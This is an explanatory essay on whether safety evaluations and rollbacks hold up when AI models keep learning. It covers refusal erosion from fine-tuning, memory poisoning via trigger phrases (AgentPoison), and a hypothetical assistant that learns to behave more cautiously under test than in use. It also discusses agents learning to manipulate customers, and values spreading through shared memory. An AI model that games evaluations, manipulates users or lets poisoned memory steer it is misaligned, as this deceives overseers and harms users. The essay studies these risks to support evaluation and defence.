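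The habit spread beyond the personality it came from. During training, the model's mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many examples containing such words in the data used to train GPT-5.5. It retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and still had the habit. Engineers had to add an instruction to suppress it in Codex, the company's coding agent. A more harmful habit, such as giving bad medical advice, could persist in the same way. To remove such a habit, developers have to replace the faulty model and trace the data it produced.

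Conditions may also have changed since the old version was current. If an updated fraud model causes 5 units of extra harm a day and its three-month-old predecessor would now cause 7, rolling back increases the harm. An operator can reduce this risk by testing the fallback on recent cases before it is needed. If neither version is safe, the operator has to restrict the system's use or switch it off.

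Customers who depend on another company's model may be unable to return to an older version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* reports that OpenAI will generally retire models two generations back, and plans to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026. A business that discovers a slow-developing fault in a newer model after that date cannot switch its staff back to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT.

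Rollback is hardest when a system has many separately adapted copies. Suppose 500 hospitals each have a sepsis model that learns from local patients. They have no single last good version to return to, so each hospital needs its own backups. Keeping daily copies for 30 days means storing 15,000 versions, few of which anyone has tested. Faults are also harder to detect. At a hospital that uses its model 200 times a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses appears about every 50 days. Pooling results across hospitals reveals a shared fault much faster, but not a fault that only one hospital's model has learned. Returning every hospital to the original shared model is simpler but may bring back errors that local learning had corrected.

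### When reversal can replace a release test

A limited release can supply the same statistical evidence as a test before release. Both need about 30,000 cases for a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses, but in a limited release the three or so bad answers this produces go to customers instead of the operator's own staff.

Reversal can therefore stand in for some testing if the operator can accept those cases and any that follow before the old version is back. Let $u$ be the number of uses of the new version per day, $r$ its failure rate and $c$ the harm from each failure. If the operator takes $D$ days to detect the fault and $R$ days to reverse it, the expected harm is

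$$H=u\,r\,c\,(D+R).$$

Nobody knows $r$ beforehand, and it can be close to 1, as it was for computers that loaded CrowdStrike's file. The operator should therefore choose $u$ so that the harm would be tolerable even if every use failed. A fault that staff detect and reverse within an hour could affect about 400 uses if there are 10,000 a day, or about 42,000 if there are a million a day.

Several things have to be true before an operator relies on this:

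- Each failure does little harm, and someone can correct it afterwards.
- Failures show up quickly in a measure other than the one the update was trained to improve.
- The operator has stored the whole old system, including its instructions, thresholds and memory, and has practised restoring it.
- Recent tests show that the old version still works acceptably.
- The release stays small until enough outcomes have arrived to reveal the faults that matter.

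Practising the rollback matters because estimates of how long it takes may be far too low. OpenAI took about 24 hours to make a planned return to a version it had been running the week before. An operator can plant a harmless fault in a small release and measure how long staff take to notice it and restore the old version. If this takes two days, $D+R$ is at least two days for faults of that kind, and probably longer for an unexpected one.

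Cursor's Tab nearly meets these conditions, although Cursor still has to test for hidden security flaws before release. The pharmacy assistant fails the first condition because one wrong dose could kill someone. It needs a dosing test before release even if the chain can restore the old version in a minute.

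## Do safety evaluations remain valid when a model keeps learning?

The pharmacy chain can at least write a dosing test because it knows what its assistant is for, but developers of a general-purpose language model cannot list its uses in advance. One model may draft contracts, advise patients and write code, so a safety evaluation samples only a tiny part of what people will ask of it.

The evaluation also covers behaviour that training can erode, such as refusing to help build a weapon. Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's other abilities, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that no "firewall" separates safety behaviour from those abilities. Later learning can therefore weaken refusals unintentionally. If the model learns separately from each user, evaluators no longer have a single model to retest.

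### What leading assistants do today

Leading assistants already change with use, mainly through memory. ChatGPT has saved facts about its users since April 2024, at first only during a conversation and in response to strong cues, such as being told to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system, which the company began releasing in June 2026, that reviews a user's past conversations in the background, records what may be useful later and updates it over time. Once the date of a planned trip to Singapore has passed, for example, the system records the trip as a past one. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, an Austrian news report, says about 1.2 billion people a week were using ChatGPT in late September 2026, though memory features vary by plan and region. Anthropic introduced memory for teams using Claude in 2025.

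Memory of this kind does not change the model's weights. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes current language models as "largely static" because of catastrophic forgetting. The public evidence therefore suggests that models are personalised through stored text, without a separate set of weights for each user. Cursor does train Composer's weights on users' reactions, but all users share the resulting versions.

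The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a November paper, not yet peer reviewed, in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights. In each session, the model received graded answers to maths problems and could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. Over eight sessions, it submitted an edit three times and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. The tests used maths tasks, so they give no evidence about refusals. The researchers want a person to approve every model made this way.

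### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Evidence that ordinary training can undo safety behaviour dates from 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues further trained two chat models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. The share that drew a clearly harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

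In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) also found that attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often after they trained models on school maths problems, film reviews and code. These attempts succeeded even more often when the training data included harmful examples.

One explanation is that safety training is shallow. It mainly changes the first few words of an answer, according to research cited in *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), so the model learns to open with a refusal. Training on thousands of maths solutions, none of which opens with a refusal, could weaken that habit.

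Guo and colleagues tested how a series of harmless updates affects a model's safety. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then code, with 5,000 examples each time, and later added finance and science. Their safety score, where higher is better, averages three measures: how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful its answers are and how free they are of social bias.

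| Training method | Start | Medical | Legal | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Ordinary training on three successive domains reduced the model's safety score by more than half, whatever their order, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. A developer who checked only general ability after each update would have missed most of the decline in safety.

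These figures call for some caution. Under the paper's formula, a model that refused every harmful request and showed no bias would still need a truthfulness score of at least 74% to start at 91.4, which looks high for a small model from 2023. The preprint also tested only two models of this size, so the table is better evidence that losses can accumulate than of how fast they would accumulate in a current system.

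### Training that protects safety behaviour

SafeAnchor, the method in the last row of the table, tries to keep new learning away from the parts of the model that matter for safety. Guo and colleagues train an adapter, the small set of extra weights described earlier. They use 500 safety examples to find the directions of change in the adapter that most affect safe answers. If the columns of a matrix $V$ hold those directions, and $g$ is the change that the new task calls for, the method removes the part of $g$ that lies along them:

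$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g.$$

In two dimensions, suppose only the first coordinate affects refusals. If the medical data would normally produce an update of $(3,4)$, the model is updated by $(0,4)$ instead.

Applying this rule strictly protected safety fairly well but lowered performance on the new tasks by 4.4 points compared with ordinary training. Guo and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule in parts of the network that matter less for safety. They also penalised changes in the model's answers to the safety examples, and tested the model on 200 harmful requests after training on each domain. If refusals had fallen more than 5% below their original rate, they gave the model a short round of safety training. The full method came within 1.3 points of ordinary training on the new tasks.

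A loss of about two points per domain is small compared with the losses under ordinary training, but if that rate continued, the score would fall to about 52 after 20 updates.

Alssum and colleagues found that several standard continual-learning methods also preserved safety better than ordinary training. The best was a form of replay that also trains the model to reproduce its earlier outputs. However, they studied single updates. In Guo and colleagues' sequence, two general-purpose methods against forgetting ended at only 52.1 and 48.7. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes choosing training examples by how they would change the model's weights, because text that looks harmless can still cause damaging changes.

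All these experiments used deliberate training runs on prepared data. They show that training can make a model less safe and that this is partly preventable, but they do not measure how quickly a model would change while learning from real users.

### When memory changes behaviour

An agent can become less safe while its weights stay fixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied agents that improve by storing records of past tasks or building their own tools. After one coding agent accumulated a memory of earlier work, the share of harmful coding requests it refused fell by nearly half. Agents also introduced security flaws when they built and reused tools. These effects came from the agents' own experience, without an attacker.

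Attackers can compromise an agent by changing very little of its memory. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted malicious examples in the memories of three kinds of agent, including one that answers questions about health records. The agents retrieved these examples only when a request contained a particular trigger phrase. The attack worked more than 80% of the time on average, with planted examples making up less than 0.1% of the memory. Performance on ordinary requests fell by no more than about 1%, so a standard test would probably have missed the problem. The attackers needed a way to write to the memory, but Dong, Xu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker can plant malicious examples through ordinary queries when an agent's users share one memory.

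Even without an attacker, users may not know what their assistant has stored. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 volunteers. ChatGPT had created about 96% of them without an explicit request. The researchers could trace 84% directly to something the user had said, but not the other 330 or so. Some of those may be reasonable inferences, but a wrong one could affect many later conversations before the user noticed it.

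### The argument that evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that such changes give a safety evaluation a "half-life". Suppose a government institute tests whether a model can give meaningful help with a biological weapon. If the model keeps learning after the test, the result becomes less reliable as the model is used, and no one is alerted when the model has changed significantly.

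The Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that updates its weights from users' reactions. It passes its tests, then changes in several ways over six months:

- Security researchers legitimately discuss software flaws with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
- Users push back when it refuses a request. Most have good reasons, so it learns to give in more often.
- It learns to recognise the style of a formal test and behaves more cautiously during tests than in ordinary use.

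The second change can happen without an attack. If 1,000 users push back on a refusal and ten of them intend harm, all 1,000 may still rate a helpful answer above another refusal. Training on those ratings rewards the model for giving in every time, because the ratings don't measure the harm that follows.

Evaluators can test a model more often as it changes, but a model that learns from every conversation may also learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off and then deleting the copy.

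The imaginary assistant's loss of refusals is a forecast. The fine-tuning experiments make it plausible but do not show that it would happen over six months of ordinary use. The Initiative itself says that continual learning at scale has not reached frontier models and may be some way off.

### Evaluating trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test every user's copy after every change. They propose studying the paths a system's behaviour may take, which they call trajectories. They describe behaviour at any moment by what the system can do, such as writing an exploit, and what it tends to do, such as refusing to write one. An evaluator would then try to work out which combinations of ability and tendency the system could reach, and where a particular copy is heading.

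To answer the first question, evaluators would build a sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies learn over many sessions. Some copies would follow scripts, including hostile ones. Others would talk to simulated users who react to what they say, or would choose their own next tasks. The evaluators would pause learning at regular intervals to run tests.

Developers could also use the results to train a second model that estimates the chance that a copy will become unsafe, given its present state and expected inputs. They could then act before it did. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within one conversation. Forecasting over months of memory or weight changes would be much harder.

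One obstacle is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. If a difference begins at size $\delta_0$ and grows at rate $\lambda$ per session, it reaches a size $\Delta$ that matters after

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

sessions. If differences double every session, one of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would add only ten more sessions of useful forecasting.

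The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states. Suppose an agent decides each borderline request by looking up three decisions from its previous session at random and following the majority. If it granted a share $x_t$ of such requests in one session, it will grant on average

$$x_{t+1}=x_t^2(3-2x_t)$$

in the next. An agent that starts by granting 45% will grant only about 2% after seven sessions, while one that starts at 55% will grant about 98%. If every copy in the sandbox starts below half, the evaluators will see all of them become stricter and may conclude that the design is safe. An attacker could also push a copy across the boundary. If the store holds 100 decisions and 45 of them granted the request, adding 11 false records of granted requests is enough.

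A single pair of diverging copies can demonstrate sensitivity, and a single unexpected end state can show that the system has more than one. But no number of copies that stay similar and reach the expected end state can prove that the system has neither problem. Whether today's assistants have these problems to a serious degree is an open empirical question, and Pacchiardi and colleagues offer the comparison with chaotic systems as a possibility.

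They also suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast. With a contractive update rule, differences between copies shrink as the copies learn from the same inputs. If each session reduces a difference by 10%, less than 1% of it remains after 44 sessions. Developers could also limit how much experience a copy accumulates between tests, or pause learning when forecasts become unreliable.

### Could a model's values change?

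Refusal rates are fairly easy to test. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and co-authors are concerned with a deeper change in the goals that guide an agent across many situations, and they describe three ways it could happen.

Developers can choose training tasks with safety in mind, but an agent that learns on the job adapts to whatever its employer rewards, which may include bad behavior. People who are paid by the hour may become less honest about their hours, and an AI sales agent could likewise learn to manipulate customers. The group cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

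An agent may also revise its goals by thinking about them. Suppose it finds that being helpful conflicts with being honest, decides always to prioritize one over the other, and stores that conclusion. Before assistants had memory, such a conclusion disappeared when the conversation ended. The agent's revised principles could be better or much worse. The group acknowledges that other researchers disagree about whether such reflection is likely, and thinks that training the model's character thoroughly might keep its values stable.

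Finally, goals might spread between copies of a model. If thousands of agents share a memory, an idea stored by one can influence the rest. Ideas that lead agents to preserve and repeat them would tend to spread more than others.

Permanent changes to an agent's values through reflection and the spread of goals through shared memory are forecasts. Some evidence points this way. For example, a habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality, but it came from the company's own training and had little to do with values.

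Subramani and co-authors consider all these risks much more serious when updates are unbounded and unreadable. An update is bounded if it cannot take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. It is readable if people can see what the agent has learned, as they can when it writes notes in plain language. A monitor can find a note such as "the user prefers that I skip the safety check", and an operator can delete it. But nobody yet has a reliable way to find and remove the same lesson when it is spread across millions of weights.

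Harmful goals might spread faster if they are stored as text, because a file of notes is much easier for an agent to copy to another system than a large model's weights. Despite this risk, the group prefers text overall.

### Is a fixed model any easier to evaluate?

Critics of the expiry argument can reply that evaluations of fixed models were never complete, because people already connect these models to new tools and data after testing. Goemans and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that long conversations can already weaken a model's safeguards. Learning therefore worsens an existing problem. However, an evaluator can repeat a test of a fixed model with a new tool and compare the results, while a copy that has learned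 for months may have a history nobody can recreate.

A second reply is that people can inspect and delete text memory. This is an advantage, but today's products provide it only in part. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers and lets them correct it. According to Kosmo, removing a fact as completely as possible also requires deleting the chats, files or connected-app content it came from. Switching memory off does not delete old chats, and ChatGPT may draw on them again if the user switches memory back on. Reading the notes is also not enough to predict their effect, because an innocent record of past work can make an agent more willing to help with something harmful.

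Learning could also make a model safer. If an agent behaves badly in a situation that no tester foresaw, its developers could correct the behaviour within hours. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 200 steps of safety training recovered 2.7 points of the safety score, and 400 steps recovered only 0.2 more. Subramani and co-authors add that an agent with a detailed memory could explain its past actions better, if it is honest. But they doubt that a method that teaches new skills well will necessarily teach better values well.

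### Rules for models that keep learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several rules for models that keep learning and says none is fully developed. A regulator could require a new evaluation once a model has changed by a set amount from the tested version, but that change is hard to measure. According to The Rio Times, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A limit on how many weights may change would therefore be a poor guide to behaviour, so regulators would need to measure changes in the model's answers.

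Developers could also separate the parts of a model that hold safety behaviour from the parts that learn. SafeAnchor does something similar, but strict protection made the new tasks harder to learn, which suggests that the separation is imperfect. The Initiative hopes that researchers will eventually monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals directly, which could take less work than testing thousands of prompts after each update. But those mechanisms may shift as the model learns. When Guo and colleagues stopped updating their map of the safety-related directions, the final score fell from 85.2 to 80.1.

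Detailed logs of what a model learned would help investigators after an accident, but a personal assistant's logs would contain private conversations. The Initiative also wants continuous certification, in which regulators can follow a model's behaviour after release. Goemans and colleagues also recommend monitoring after deployment, as well as rules for the whole system around a model, including its tools. They expect tests before release to remain useful. The AI Act's exception for learning systems helps less here, because a provider must describe changes in advance and users' conversations will determine many of them.

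### Measuring how long an evaluation lasts

The Initiative also wants evaluators to report a validity horizon, the period for which their results should hold. An experiment could estimate one. Researchers would first set a safety limit, for example that a copy may comply with no more than 2% of a fixed set of harmful requests. If $\tau$ is the number of sessions before a randomly chosen copy first exceeds that limit, the horizon is the largest $t$ for which

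$$P(\tau\le t)\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of unsafe copies that the evaluators will tolerate.

Researchers could start with 900 copies of one release: 300 with learning switched off, 300 with text memory and 300 that also change their weights. All three groups would serve the same mix of simulated users. After 10, 20, 50 and 100 sessions, the researchers would duplicate each copy, switch off learning in the duplicate, test it and delete it. The group without learning would show how much the results vary by chance. Comparing the other two groups would show whether an evaluation stays valid for longer with text memory alone than when the weights also change.

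If none of the 300 copies with memory exceeded the limit at any test up to session 100, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of copies with similar users would exceed it at those points. They would need a separate trial with hostile users, because an attacker could shorten the horizon drastically. They should also give some pairs of copies almost identical histories to see whether their behaviour diverges.

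Simulated users are the weakest part of this design. The researchers would therefore have to repeat the tests on copies belonging to real users who consented, and check whether the sandbox had predicted the results. They would need to do this for several releases before relying on the forecast for a new one.

Even a successful trial could miss problems that affect many users of a very popular product. One per cent of 1.2 billion users is 12 million people, and a trial of 300 copies would probably miss an end state that only one copy in 10,000 reaches. Developers could still use the result cautiously. If the horizon were 100 sessions, they could retest each copy's memory, or return it to a tested state, before the copy reached that horizon.
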